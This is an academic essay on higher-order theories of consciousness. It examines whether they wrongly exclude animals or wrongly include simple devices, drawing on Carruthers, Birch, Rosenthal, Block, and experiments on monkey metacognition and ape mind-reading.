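An incomplete theory is not yet a chauvinist one. If a theorist has not said what a thought is, the theory doesn't deny consciousness to dogs, because it has no implications about dogs either way. For chauvinism, the theorist has to adopt a demanding requirement and conclude that some conscious animals fail it. Carruthers did adopt a demanding requirement, in the dispositional theory that he has since abandoned. His reasoning was as follows:

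1. A perception is phenomenally conscious only if it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about that perception.
2. Chimpanzees may well have no such faculty.
3. If they have none, they have no phenomenally conscious perceptions.
4. If chimpanzees have none, probably no animals other than humans do.

For the second step, Carruthers relied mainly on the work of Daniel Povinelli, whose experiments suggested that chimpanzees do not understand what it is for someone to see. He presented the conclusion as conditional, saying he had "no axe to grind" and would accept that chimpanzees are conscious if they turned out to have higher-order thoughts.

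This theory meets the demand behind the other-systems argument better than many of its rivals. It implies that any creature with the right faculty, connected in the right way, has conscious perceptions, and that any creature without it has none. Finding out which animals have the faculty is difficult, but the theory specifies what to look for. Critics are more certain that a chimpanzee with a broken arm feels pain than they are of any theory of consciousness, so they reject any theory that implies the chimpanzee may feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a well-known objection to dispositional theories is that they exclude most animals, and critics can raise the same objection against any higher-order theory. Other philosophers keep the theory and reject the claim about animals, as Seacord (2011) does in *Animals, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Higher-Order Theories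 of Mind*.

Carruthers thinks the conflict with common sense is no evidence against his theory, because he can explain why people would believe in animal consciousness even if it did not exist. When we wonder what a cat's perceptions are like, we imagine having them. These images are phenomenally conscious, so the cat's perceptions seem conscious to us too. This might explain the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. We imagine other people's experiences in the same way, and we are right to think those are conscious.

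Carruthers also answers Robert Lurz, who argued in 2002 that we explain animals' behaviour as we explain our own, by appeal to conscious experience. If a shopper picks a tomato because of her conscious experience of its red colour, we should say the same of a monkey that picks a red fruit. Carruthers replies that the shopper chooses the tomato because she sees that it is red, believes that red ones are ripe and wants a ripe one. All of this could be true of the monkey. He says the shopper's perception also represents *seeming red*, which on his theory is what makes it conscious, but that she would have chosen the same tomato without that. He admits that there is no evidence for this last claim independent of his theory. His reply weakens one argument for consciousness in monkeys, but it gives someone who doesn't already accept the theory no reason to think that monkeys lack consciousness.

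His verdict is also difficult to test. A chimpanzee that told us about its experiences would show that it had thoughts about them, and so would count as conscious on his theory. Only creatures that cannot report their experiences could be counterexamples, so the critic has to rely on a judgement about pain or perception in a creature that can't describe it. That judgement may still be right. Most people would say they know infants feel pain, even though infants can't tell them so.

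### Between the extremes

Doerig and colleagues argue that both extreme readings of higher-order thought theory fail, and conclude that intermediate readings "may face a mix" of the two problems. They end the paper with the more general point that if theorists identify consciousness with something precise, a small network can probably have it, while if they identify it with something vague, nobody can tell which other systems have it.

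A requirement can fail at both extremes and still work in between. The two-stage device has a setting too, the distance from zero at which its output changes to "reliable." At a setting of 0, every answer counts as reliable, and at a setting of 5 only about three in 100,000 do. Neither is much use, but 1 works quite well. So do 0.9 and 1.1, and nothing in the design favours one of them. A purpose would give a reason to choose a particular setting. If the device is supposed to mark an answer "reliable" only when that answer is at least 95% likely to be right, the formula given earlier fixes the setting at about 1.47. A higher-order theorist who could say what higher-order representation is for might find a threshold in the same way, but would still have to show that the purpose has something to do with consciousness.

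Doerig and colleagues also combine two separable differences between their extreme readings, how much each requires and how precisely it states the requirement. "A two-stage computation" is precise and undemanding, while "human thinking" is demanding and vague. A third kind of theory could be both precise and demanding, with a detailed account of the concepts, inferences and forms of self-representation that a higher-order thought requires. It might exclude all small networks, and we could use it to decide what to look for in other animals. It could still be chauvinist, depending on what we found.

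Doerig and colleagues' best evidence for the general pattern is that many of the precise theories they reviewed apply to very small networks. But several of those theories use quite general ideas that are easy to satisfy, such as recurrence or broadcasting information through a network. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory may be an exception. It holds that people attribute consciousness to themselves because their brains build a simplified model of their own attention. Doerig and colleagues accept that building such a model plausibly takes a reasonable amount of complexity, so the small-network argument seems not to apply. They add that it might apply once someone defines the modelling in computational terms.

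For higher-order theories, Doerig and colleagues do not take an intermediate reading of the requirement, build a small network that meets it, and identify a conscious animal that fails it. They say that higher-order thought theory has no clear-cut mechanism yet, which makes it hard to judge how far either argument applies. So they have given a good reason to demand a mechanism from higher-order theorists, but have only suggested that the demand cannot be met.

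The requirement that the higher-order state represent the first-order state, and not just the world, makes a better case for their claim. Researchers have removed half of a monkey's primary visual cortex and trained the monkey to press a key whenever no light appeared. When a light appeared in the blind half of its visual field, the monkey pressed the key, although it could distinguish such lights in other tests. Many people infer from this that a monkey with normal sight sees lights consciously. Carruthers points out that pressing the key need only mean "there is no light," not "I do not see a light." The five-unit device raises the same question, because its "reliable" may be about the signal or about its own answer. Both the monkey and the device fail if a higher-order theorist requires clear evidence that a state is about another state. If the state only has to track how well perception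 is going, the monkey may pass, but so may the device.

To separate the monkey from the device, the theorist can point out that the monkey also learns, remembers, plans and recognises other monkeys, while the device does none of these things. But most of these abilities concern the world, so they help only if they show that the monkey can also represent its own seeing, or if the theorist can explain why they turn a simple signal about perception into a thought about it. Seacord argues that experiments on mind-reading and metacognition, together with evidence from neurophysiology and evolution, show that at least some animals form higher-order thoughts. If so, a theorist can set the requirement above anything the device can do and still include those animals.

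## Why does evidence from humans not settle the requirement?

A theorist who wants a requirement that the monkey meets and the five-unit device fails needs evidence about where to set it. We can learn a good deal from experiments on people about which of a person's states are conscious, because people can report what they are conscious of. We can learn much less from these experiments about what a creature needs in order to have conscious states at all.

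### The same brain with and without awareness

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes a masking experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea. They flashed a pair of arrowheads pointing left or right, then showed a target and asked people which side of the screen it was on. They masked some of the arrowheads so that people did not consciously see them. Both masked and unmasked arrowheads made people readier to respond on the side the arrowheads pointed to. People who consciously saw the arrowheads also learned what their direction predicted about the target's position. When the experimenters reversed the relation, these people adapted within a block of 100 trials. People who had not consciously seen the arrowheads did not adapt, though they might have over thousands of trials.

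The experiment doesn't show that people failed to learn because they were unaware of seeing the masked arrowheads. Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, points out that unconscious states usually carry a much weaker signal than comparable conscious ones, especially in masking, and that this alone could explain the difference. A fair test would compare conscious and unconscious states with signals of roughly equal strength.

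It is also unclear how often people in such experiments perceive something wholly unconsciously. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients rate their experience on a four-level scale, from none to clear, instead of being asked whether they saw anything. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* reports that stroke patients' accuracy correlated with their reported awareness, so the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of them. Some experiments may therefore compare clear experience with faint experience.

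Even a perfect contrast would leave the requirement open. Everyone in the arrowhead experiment had language, the capacity for mind-reading, and a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, and the mask removed none of these. Let H be the higher-order process that the theorist thinks was present for the visible arrowheads and absent for the masked ones. The theorist could adopt any hypothesis of this form:

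A state is conscious if and only if H represents it and its owner has every ability in the set X.

X can contain any selection of the three abilities, or none, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses. All eight agree about every trial in the experiment, but they disagree about other systems:

| System | Hypotheses that allow it conscious states |
|---|---|
| Adult human, with H and all three abilities | 8 of 8 |
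| Animal with H, mind-reading and the belief system | 4 of 8 |
| Animal with H and the belief system | 2 of 8 |
| Device with H alone | 1 of 8 |

These counts are not probabilities, because the eight hypotheses need not be equally likely. With ten background abilities instead of three, there would be 1,024 hypotheses, and no number of further trials on healthy adults would eliminate any of them.

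The same problem arises in setting the minimum for H itself. Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that a visible arrowhead gets a higher-order representation that scores 9 and a masked one gets none. Then any minimum above 0 and up to 9 fits the data. Faint stimuli could narrow the range if a theorist could say how much higher-order representation accompanies a faint glimpse. But the person still has all the other abilities, so the result might not apply to a creature without them.

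Brain imaging has the same limitation. Some blindsight patients are blind in only part of the visual field, so researchers can compare conscious and unconscious vision within one person. *A little history goes a long way* reports that the prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious vision. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* reports that electrodes inside people's skulls recorded activity there linked to visual awareness 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared. Such findings may show where the human brain carries out H, but they don't show whether something else could do the same job in an animal with no prefrontal cortex, such as an octopus.

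### Demanding and undemanding conditions

Birch calls the resulting problem a dilemma of demandingness. His main example is global workspace theory, on which a state is conscious when a central system broadcasts its content to many other systems, including those for verbal report, planning and reasoning. He assumes for the sake of argument that the theory is exactly right for adults who can report their experiences. Read cautiously, it then applies only to those adults and has no implications for animals.

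Read more ambitiously, it implies that a global broadcast produces consciousness wherever it occurs. We then need to know what counts as a global broadcast. Birch takes up Carruthers's question of whether the remaining network is enough if a brain loses its system for verbal report, its capacity for mind-reading, or both. If any broadcasting network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, but if a creature needs every system that receives the broadcast in humans, no other animal is conscious. To find out which systems are dispensable, we would first need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what we wanted the theory to tell us.

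A theorist can avoid this by starting from a less demanding condition. Merker held that mechanisms in the midbrain, which evolved long before the cortex, are sufficient for consciousness. Barron and Klein extended his theory to insects because the central complex, a region of the insect brain, also models the moving animal in its surroundings.

Evidence for Merker's theory has to come from people without a working cortex, who cannot report experiences. Merker interviewed carers of children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex, and analysed thousands of the carers' emails. The children seemed to recognise people and respond to them emotionally. But they retained varying amounts of cortex, which might explain their responses. Blindsight is also a problem for the theory, because patients with the condition have an intact midbrain but report seeing nothing in part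 of their visual field.

Barron and Klein also cite a study by Långsjö and colleagues in which the midbrain played an important role as people woke from anaesthesia. Parts of the cortex were active too, and the researchers counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command. That is weak evidence of experience, because unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

Evidence from humans gives good support for demanding sufficient conditions for consciousness, but the animals in dispute don't meet them. They do meet undemanding conditions, but there is little evidence that those are sufficient. For a higher-order theory, a demanding condition might be everything that goes into an adult's thought that she is seeing red, and an undemanding one might be any signal about the state of one's own senses. To show that the signal alone is enough, researchers would need evidence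 of consciousness in someone who had only the signal, and that person could not tell them about it.

Shevlin (2021) raises a closely related difficulty in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*. Other animals and artificial systems are unlikely to have exactly the same mental architecture as humans, so a theorist has to decide how specifically to describe the human mechanism. *The specificity problem*, a blog summary of the paper, gives candidates for a higher-order theory that include the ability to tell internally caused sensory changes from externally caused ones, the ability to assess one's confidence, and a full capacity for mind-reading. Adult humans have all three, so each description fits them.

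Birch's question about which systems a creature could lose differs slightly from this one. Two theorists could agree that every part of the human mechanism is necessary and still disagree about how closely another creature's parts must resemble ours. One might require a thought with concepts such as *seeing*, while the other might accept any state that does a similar job.

Birch and Shevlin are concerned with what we can know, whereas Block's 1978 dilemma is about which theory is true. Birch's dilemma would remain even if one higher-order theory, with one setting, were exactly right, because we might have no way of finding out which. A well-supported but demanding sufficient condition also does not make a theory chauvinist. If everyone with a complete set of human abilities is conscious, it does not follow that a dog is unconscious unless the complete set is also necessary for consciousness.

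Another difference is that a critic who accuses a theory of chauvinism has to be confident that the excluded animal is conscious, whereas in Birch's dilemma we don't know whether it is. A critic therefore can't raise both problems about the same animal. If we are confident enough that dogs are conscious to reject any theory that excludes them, we can use that confidence as evidence for removing from X every ability that dogs lack. Birch's problem would then concern animals such as bees, about which few people are equally confident.

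This assumes that there is a fact to find, but Birch argues in another paper, on materialism and the moral status of animals, that on one form of materialism there may be none. Several properties may coincide in humans but be distributed differently among other animals, and nothing may determine which of them our concept of consciousness refers to.

### Duplicates, indicators and machines

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) asks what we could know about a creature that behaves and thinks much as we do but has very different insides. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data's states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours, so pain makes him moan, for instance. But Data need not obey laws that only psychologists know about, and the silicon mechanisms that produce his behaviour have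 nothing relevant in common with our brains. Block also stipulates that Data has no crucial parts that are themselves organised like people, so he is not a version of the head full of little men.

Meeting Data would give anyone reason to think he was conscious. Block argues that this reason loses its force once we learn that Data isn't human. But being made of silicon isn't a good reason to conclude that he lacks experiences either. Block also claims that we have no idea what evidence would settle the question, though he allows that we might some day. One could object that if experiences cause our moans, they must also cause Data's. Block replies that a hydraulic computer and an electronic one can perform the same computations, but we can't infer that the electronic one contains fluid just because the hydraulic one does.

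The problem arises only for people who think both that consciousness probably has a physical nature and that we cannot define it in terms of thought or function. A higher-order theorist may reject the second view and say that being in a conscious state is the same thing as being suitably aware of being in it. If Data's thoughts about his own states give him that awareness, he is conscious. A theorist who instead offers the higher-order theory as a scientific hypothesis about experience has to explain how evidence from human brains could support it for a creature like Data. Making the requirement more or less demanding would not help, since Data has all the thoughts about his own states that common sense attributes to us. Block adds that real animals such as the octopus raise the same question in a more complicated form, because they differ from us in both physical structure and behaviour.

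Instead of applying a theory, researchers often look for behaviour that indicates consciousness. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a person hears a tone and, after a gap of perhaps a second, feels a puff of air on the eye. Clark and Squire found that people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were connected. So an animal that can learn this may be conscious.

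Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, argue that the inference confuses *unconscious* processes, which occur in beings that also have conscious states, with *nonconscious* beings, which have no conscious states. Clark and Squire compared people who were aware of the connection with people who weren't, but all of them were conscious beings. To validate trace conditioning as an indicator of consciousness, researchers would have to show that nonconscious beings can't do it, and they can't identify those beings without already having a valid indicator. A nonconscious animal might have evolved a different way to learn across a gap.

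Caution is needed because learning that often involves conscious experience in people also occurs in much simpler systems. Birch notes that the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain. Another problem is that whether an animal shows an indicator, such as the relevant kind of trace conditioning, can depend on how specifically we describe it. Honeybees can learn to associate an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learn the length of the gap, as Clark and Squire's subjects did.

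McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, draws a stronger conclusion about AI. He asks us to imagine an AI system that works on present-day principles and has every feature that researchers would count as strong evidence of consciousness in an organism. He argues that:

1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, one that tells us why certain states are conscious instead of occurring unconsciously.
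2. Without a deep explanation, we cannot justify a verdict on whether this system is conscious.
3. So we cannot justify a verdict.

McClelland defends the second premise with global workspace theory. The evidence may show that broadcast states are conscious in organisms, but it can't show whether broadcasting is sufficient by itself or only in a living body. The same is true of higher-order representation. He thinks there is no real evidence either way about the imagined system, rather than evenly balanced evidence, because the features that would count as evidence in an animal don't count as evidence in a machine.

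McClelland still allows cautious conclusions about animals, which is the part of his position that most needs defending. If we don't know why broadcasting produces consciousness in humans, it isn't obvious why we may extend the theory to a chimpanzee, which shares more of our ancestry and biology, let alone to an octopus, which is only distantly related to us. McClelland needs a reason to think that being alive matters more than the other differences between an octopus and a person. Someone who gives such a reason has started to explain what consciousness depends on, and could then apply that explanation to machines.

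### Starting from humans anyway

Rosenthal accepts that theories of consciousness come from the study of humans, and argues that they must. He defends Daniel Dennett's principle that we should develop the best theory we can of human consciousness and then see which animals it applies to. He thinks we know what the word "conscious" refers to only because we know the human case. Without it, we would apply the word to animals based on impressions and might pick out all sorts of unrelated abilities. The lack of agreement about theories doesn't show that we can do without one, just as people needed a theory to understand motion before they had a good one.

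Rosenthal objects that behavioural markers reveal mental states without revealing whether those states are conscious. In the 1960s, surgeons in Lawrence Weiskrantz's laboratory removed the primary visual cortex of a macaque named Helen. After adjusting, she could walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. People lose conscious vision when they lose this part of the brain, so Rosenthal concludes that Helen did all this without conscious vision.

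Rosenthal treats it as beyond serious question that Helen, a monkey, saw without consciousness, but this depends on extrapolating from humans to monkeys. TN, the only known person with total blindsight like Helen's, can avoid obstacles, but less fluently than she did. Rosenthal suggests that TN, who was injured at 52, may have relied on conscious vision for too long to adjust. Another possibility is that Helen had recovered some conscious vision. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is right. This supports Rosenthal's objection to markers but weakens his own use of the case.

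Rosenthal instead proposes an indirect test for animals, based on the kind of experiment Carruthers discussed, in which monkeys respond to a light on their blind side as if there were none. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig let three such macaques touch either the position of a stimulus on a screen or an area that meant "no stimulus." The monkeys never chose "no stimulus" for stimuli on their normal side. Rosenthal infers that their normal vision is conscious, because they did not report stimuli there as absent, as they would if the vision were unconscious.

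This follows only if monkeys have conscious states. A nonconscious monkey might touch the right position when its visual signal is strong and respond "no stimulus" when it is weak. Browning and Veit's distinction therefore applies to this test too.

Rosenthal is right that we have to start from humans, but this does not tell us how far to generalise. Like Berger and Mylopoulos, whom he cites, he holds that higher-order theories use humans only to fix what a conscious state is. Someone who agrees could choose the simplest of the eight hypotheses, that H alone is enough, since nothing in the human data requires language or mind-reading as well. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. But this hypothesis also counts any device with H as conscious, so only a demanding account of H could then exclude simple machines.

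Evidence from brain injury could do more, because injury removes some human abilities and leaves others. If a patient lost the capacity for mind-reading but still described vivid visual experiences, four of the eight hypotheses would be false. Enough such cases could narrow the range of hypotheses considerably. But this method relies on patients describing their experiences, so it can never show that consciousness doesn't require the abilities needed to describe them.

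If we accept the common judgement that infants feel pain, their lack of language also eliminates four hypotheses, but that judgement doesn't rest on reports. Rosenthal has a theoretical reason to agree that infants have conscious sensations. He argues that they must learn which sights go with which sounds, such as a mother's face and her voice, and that this takes simple thoughts about their own sensations. But if we classify infants as conscious because his theory implies it, we can't use them to test the theory.

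Reports from memory might extend the evidence a little. Someone who loses language after a stroke and later recovers it may be able to describe what she experienced in between, and her account would be evidence that consciousness does not need language. But she could describe only what she remembered, so her account would not show whether consciousness needs memory.

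## Do thoughts and concepts give a principled threshold?

Since experiments on people leave the requirement open, a higher-order theorist may look for it in the theory itself. Rosenthal's version requires a *thought* about one's own state, and many philosophers hold that nobody can think about a mental state without having a concept of it. Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, mention this as a common reason for denying that animals think about their own minds. A higher-order theorist can hope that requiring concepts will still include some animals, such as monkeys and dogs, if they have simple concepts of seeing and feeling. The requirement would also exclude the five-unit device that labels its answers "reliable", which has no concepts on any ordinary view.

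### A condition that fits any species

In *HOTT and heavy*, Berger and Mylopoulos (2024) defend a threshold of this kind against Birch's dilemma of demandingness. They reply that higher-order thought theory typically starts from the commonsense, species-neutral condition that a state is not conscious if its owner is in no way aware of it. This condition doesn't mention language, a cortex or human beings, so it applies to a dog as directly as to a person.

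A neutral motivation alone would not keep higher-order thought theory from being too liberal. Berger and Mylopoulos compare it with integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how integrated a system's parts are. Integrated information theory may also have a neutral motivation, but on typical interpretations it implies that simple systems such as logic gates are conscious. They claim that higher-order thought theory avoids this result, and the natural reason to think so is that it requires a conscious system to have concepts.

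They also argue that many animals can meet the demand. Some concepts may be harder to acquire than others because they depend on more concepts. Nobody can have the concept of a mortgage without concepts of debt and property, but the concept of red seems to need much less. If the concept of seeing is more like that of red, an animal might learn it fairly easily. Berger and Mylopoulos suggest that all concepts might come from perceptions that are unconscious and involve no concepts. If so, an animal could learn the concept of seeing without already having conscious experiences, and the theory would not be circular.

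The neutral condition requires awareness but does not specify what awareness consists in. Lycan accepted the condition when he defended inner sense, yet he did not require concepts. Requiring them therefore needs a separate argument, and Rosenthal offers one based on verbal reports. He argues that when I say that I see something, I express my thought that I see it, so the awareness that makes my seeing conscious must be a thought. But this argument starts from people who can talk, and a critic can ask whether awareness must take the same form in creatures that cannot.

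### Conscious sensations and unconscious thoughts

Rosenthal argues that infants need thoughts about their sensations to learn which sights go with which sounds. He extends this argument to other animals, and therefore expects very many of them to have conscious sensations.

Rosenthal doesn't expect creatures without language to have conscious thoughts. In his view, children first learn to describe other people as thinking things by listening to adults. They then learn that being disposed to say something goes with thinking it, and eventually they can tell what they think without noticing any such disposition. Creatures without language can't do this. On this account, a dog's pain may be conscious while its belief that there is food in the cupboard is not. Rosenthal counts this in the theory's favour, because most people are confident that animals have conscious perceptions but unsure whether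 they have conscious thoughts.

Rosenthal discusses an objection to his account of sensations. Perhaps the infant connects a face with a voice, which are both things in the world, and has no thought about its sensations. He replies that the infant has no access to faces and voices apart from the sensations they cause. But that doesn't show that the infant has thoughts about those sensations, because we can learn about one thing by means of another without thinking about the second. Infants see faces only by means of light, and they presumably have no thoughts about light.

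Another objection is that statistical learning could explain the connections between senses. Rosenthal answers that the infant surely has a concept of its mother and, on hearing her voice, expects to see her. But it could instead expect her to be there, which requires a concept of her but not of seeing. A simple machine can also learn such a connection with only a light sensor, a sound sensor and a link between them that grows stronger whenever both are active. If Rosenthal is to exclude that machine, the infant's thoughts must contain something the link lacks.

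Gennaro (2018), in *Consciousness*, also argues that higher-order thoughts are less sophisticated than they first appear. One of his examples is Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's work with scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. Days after hiding crickets, which spoil, and nuts, which keep, the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and when. Gennaro takes this as evidence that they have a sense of themselves over time, and so a concept of "I" that could figure in a higher-order thought. But the memory could also be first-order, because a jay may keep track of how old the food is without thinking about its own past, as a person can by reading the date on a box in the freezer.

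Gennaro concludes that higher-order thought theory may exclude more animals from consciousness than other theories do, perhaps insects and crustaceans among them, but that it doesn't exclude most animals. He expects dogs, lions and pigs to qualify as conscious, along with monkeys and dolphins.

Rosenthal wants to test such conclusions with change blindness, which psychologists have found in animals as different as chimpanzees and pigeons. Researchers would look for occasions when an animal indicates that it sees no change but its other behaviour shows that its visual system has registered one. It would then have perceived the change unconsciously. Rosenthal would infer that when the same animal indicates a change, it sees the change consciously.

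A device with two cut-offs could produce the same pattern without having a concept of seeing. Suppose it measures how much a picture has changed, turns its camera towards any change above 1, and responds "change" only above 2. If the change measures 1.5, it turns its camera but responds "no change." Rosenthal could reply that monkeys resemble us in many ways that the device does not. That is a good reason to interpret the two differently, but then the resemblance supports the conclusion about monkeys as much as the experiment does.

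### Monkeys that decline a test

Experiments on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, look like more direct evidence. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed macaques an image and, after a delay, tested whether they could match it. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. The monkeys declined more often after long delays. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they also did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both kinds of test.

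Later experiments made the task harder. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in sequence and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together, and they were more likely to avoid those tests. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers. Each monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, it chose either a high-confidence icon, which brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, or a low-confidence icon, which brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

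A simple rule could produce these bets. Suppose a large reward is worth three small ones, and let *p* be the probability that the monkey's answer is right. The high-confidence icon is then worth 3*p* small rewards on average and the low-confidence icon is worth 1, so the high-confidence icon is the better choice when *p* is above 1/3. A monkey that touched one of the nine pictures at random would be right only 1/9 of the time, so it would do better with the low-confidence icon. If a picture's familiarity tends to rise with *p*, the monkey can learn from the rewards how familiar a picture has to feel before the high-confidence icon is the better choice. It can do this without a concept of memory, and the two-stage device could follow the same rule by comparing a number with a cut-off.

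Further experiments make it unlikely that the monkeys learned something narrower, such as avoiding certain images. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, tested whether the behaviour carried over to new situations. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenters had given them no image to remember. These results fit a rule about familiarity, since an image that a monkey never saw leaves no trace in memory.

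Hampton (2019) thinks that some metacognition in monkeys appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. Gennaro adds that attributing such a state to an animal can be simpler than constructing an elaborate first-order explanation. But a first-order explanation can be as simple as a cut-off on familiarity. Even explaining the test of order requires only a measure of how easily the monkey can separate two memories in time.

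Berger and Mylopoulos would welcome evidence that animals are aware of their own thoughts, but they do not rely on these experiments. They note that an animal might assess whether a state is accurate without using any concept of a mental state, or that a process in its brain might do so without the animal having any thought about it. Rosenthal is more optimistic. He argues that metacognition must represent first-order states, and that a higher-order thought is less demanding because it does not assess them.

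This comparison assumes that the two abilities differ only in how much they demand. The two-stage device assesses its answers but doesn't classify them as cases of seeing. A higher-order thought classifies a state without assessing it, so a creature could have the first ability and lack the second. Rosenthal's use of the monkeys is also hard to reconcile with his claim that animals probably have no thoughts about their own thoughts. If a monkey represents its memory of an image when it declines a test, it seems to have a higher-order state about a cognitive state, without any language. He could say that the monkey represents only how strong the memory is, not what the memory is of, but then its higher-order state looks much like the device's output "unreliable."

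### What apes know about barriers

Experiments on how animals understand other creatures are more relevant to the concept of seeing. In the Povinelli experiments that Carruthers relied on, chimpanzees asked for food as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Apes do better when they have to compete for food. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* cites evidence that apes tend to go for food that a dominant ape cannot see. Gennaro describes similar results from Laurie Santos and her colleagues, whose rhesus monkeys preferred to take grapes from a silent container over a noisy one when a human competitor was looking away.

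An animal could do all this by following rules about behaviour, such as staying away from food that another's eyes are pointing at. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. Some apes discovered that a new barrier was see-through and others that it was opaque, although the two barriers looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which a person saw someone hide an object under one of two boxes. While she was behind the barrier, the object was moved and then taken away. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked when she returned. Only the apes that had found the barrier to be opaque looked in anticipation towards the box where she had last seen the object.

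Both groups had watched her behave in exactly the same way, so a rule about her behaviour alone can't explain the difference. What the apes had learned from their own experience must have mattered. Fumihiro Kano still planned to test further explanations that don't involve mind-reading, according to Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019). The apes may have learned only that the barrier blocks the line between a pair of eyes and an object, and may have only the thin concept of seeing, which concerns lines of sight.

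*The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* argues that more experiments will not settle this dispute, because its participants disagree about what it takes to represent something. In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, Povinelli (2020) is even more pessimistic and describes the whole field as stuck on conceptual problems it hardly acknowledges.

Another drawback of using the ability that the apes showed in the barrier test as a threshold is that it would exclude dogs, on present evidence. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*, a later study, reports that dogs did not show this ability. This doesn't mean that dogs lack every concept of seeing, because an animal can have a concept and fail a particular test of it.

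### Could an engineer build the concept?

If a concept of seeing is as easy to acquire as Berger and Mylopoulos suggest, so that apes, monkeys and dogs all have one, then whatever makes it easy for a dog to learn might also make it easy for an engineer to build into a device. Berger and Mylopoulos say that their account of how animals acquire concepts is compatible with virtually any theory of what gives concepts their content, but these theories have very different implications for whether a small device could have a concept of seeing.

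On an inferential-role theory, a state is a concept of seeing because of the inferences it takes part in. The engineer could give the five-unit device such inferences by adding a few more units. One would stand for "I see A", switch off when a shutter covers the sensor, and make the device take a second reading when the first is unreliable. Another would stand for "you see A" and switch on when nothing blocks the path between A and another device's sensor. The theorist can reply that a real concept of seeing supports many more inferences, for example that someone who sees a straight stick in water may wrongly believe it is bent. If the concept requires every inference an adult would make, dogs and infants lack it. If it requires only some of them, the theorist has to say which, and why those matter for consciousness.

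Other theorists, such as Karen Neander, hold that a concept represents whatever it evolved to track. This view can include animals with quite simple brains. It excludes the engineer's device because the device has no evolutionary history, so a device with the same circuits could qualify if it had evolved. The engineer might breed one by making random variants, keeping those that best detect their own errors, and repeating the process thousands of times. Evolution has also produced very simple monitoring. Many animals' eyes become less sensitive in bright light, and a circuit that detects how active the light receptors are and turns them down seems to have the function of tracking a sensory state. The theorist needs some further reason to deny that this circuit has a concept of that state.

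The language-of-thought hypothesis says that thinking uses mental symbols that combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence, so a creature that can think "I see A and you hear B" can also think "I hear B and you see A." This requirement may not rule out a small device. Two subjects ("I" and "you"), two verbs ("see" and "hear") and two signals (A and B) form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 simple thoughts, and three two-way switches can represent each of them.

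The theorist could require thoughts of unlimited complexity, such as "I see that you see that I see A." That would exclude a handful of switches, but a short computer program can build and interpret such sentences to any depth its memory allows. Animals may do worse than the program. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and animal minds are deeply discontinuous, because animals fall short of the systematic, higher-order reasoning about relations that a symbol system makes possible. Jerry Fodor, who introduced the modern form of the language of thought hypothesis, however, attributed a language of thought to animals. Starzak and Newen describe other views, including José Bermúdez's, on which animals' beliefs are more like maps or diagrams and cannot be about other beliefs.

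| Theory of concepts | What keeps a small device from having a concept of seeing | Animals it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role, few inferences | Nothing | Hardly any |
| Inferential role, all the inferences adults make | The number of inferences | All of them, and human infants |
| Evolved tracking | Its lack of an evolutionary history | Those that never evolved a way to track sensory states |
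| Language of thought, a few combinable symbols | Nothing | Those that think in maps or images |
| Language of thought, unlimited complexity | Lack of memory, though a short program succeeds | Probably most or all |

The last row is the most damaging for a higher-order theorist. If higher-order representation depends on how complex a system's combinations of symbols can be, the short program scores higher than the dog. Almost everyone would call the program unconscious and the dog conscious, so no threshold on this scale could classify both correctly. The theorist can object that the program's symbols don't mean anything, but then has to use inference or tracking to explain what would give them meaning. An evolutionary requirement would exclude the program, but a dog that fails the syntax test would still be excluded.

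Berger and Mylopoulos also distinguish mental states of the whole creature from processes in its parts, and allow that a creature-level state can be unconscious. This offers another way to exclude the device, because its first stage may not have a mental state. They note that the distinction requires an account of creature-level mental states that doesn't presuppose consciousness, and suggest that functionalism could provide one by describing those states' causal roles. The theorist would then have to say how rich those roles must be, which is the problem Block originally raised for functionalism, now applied to first-order states.

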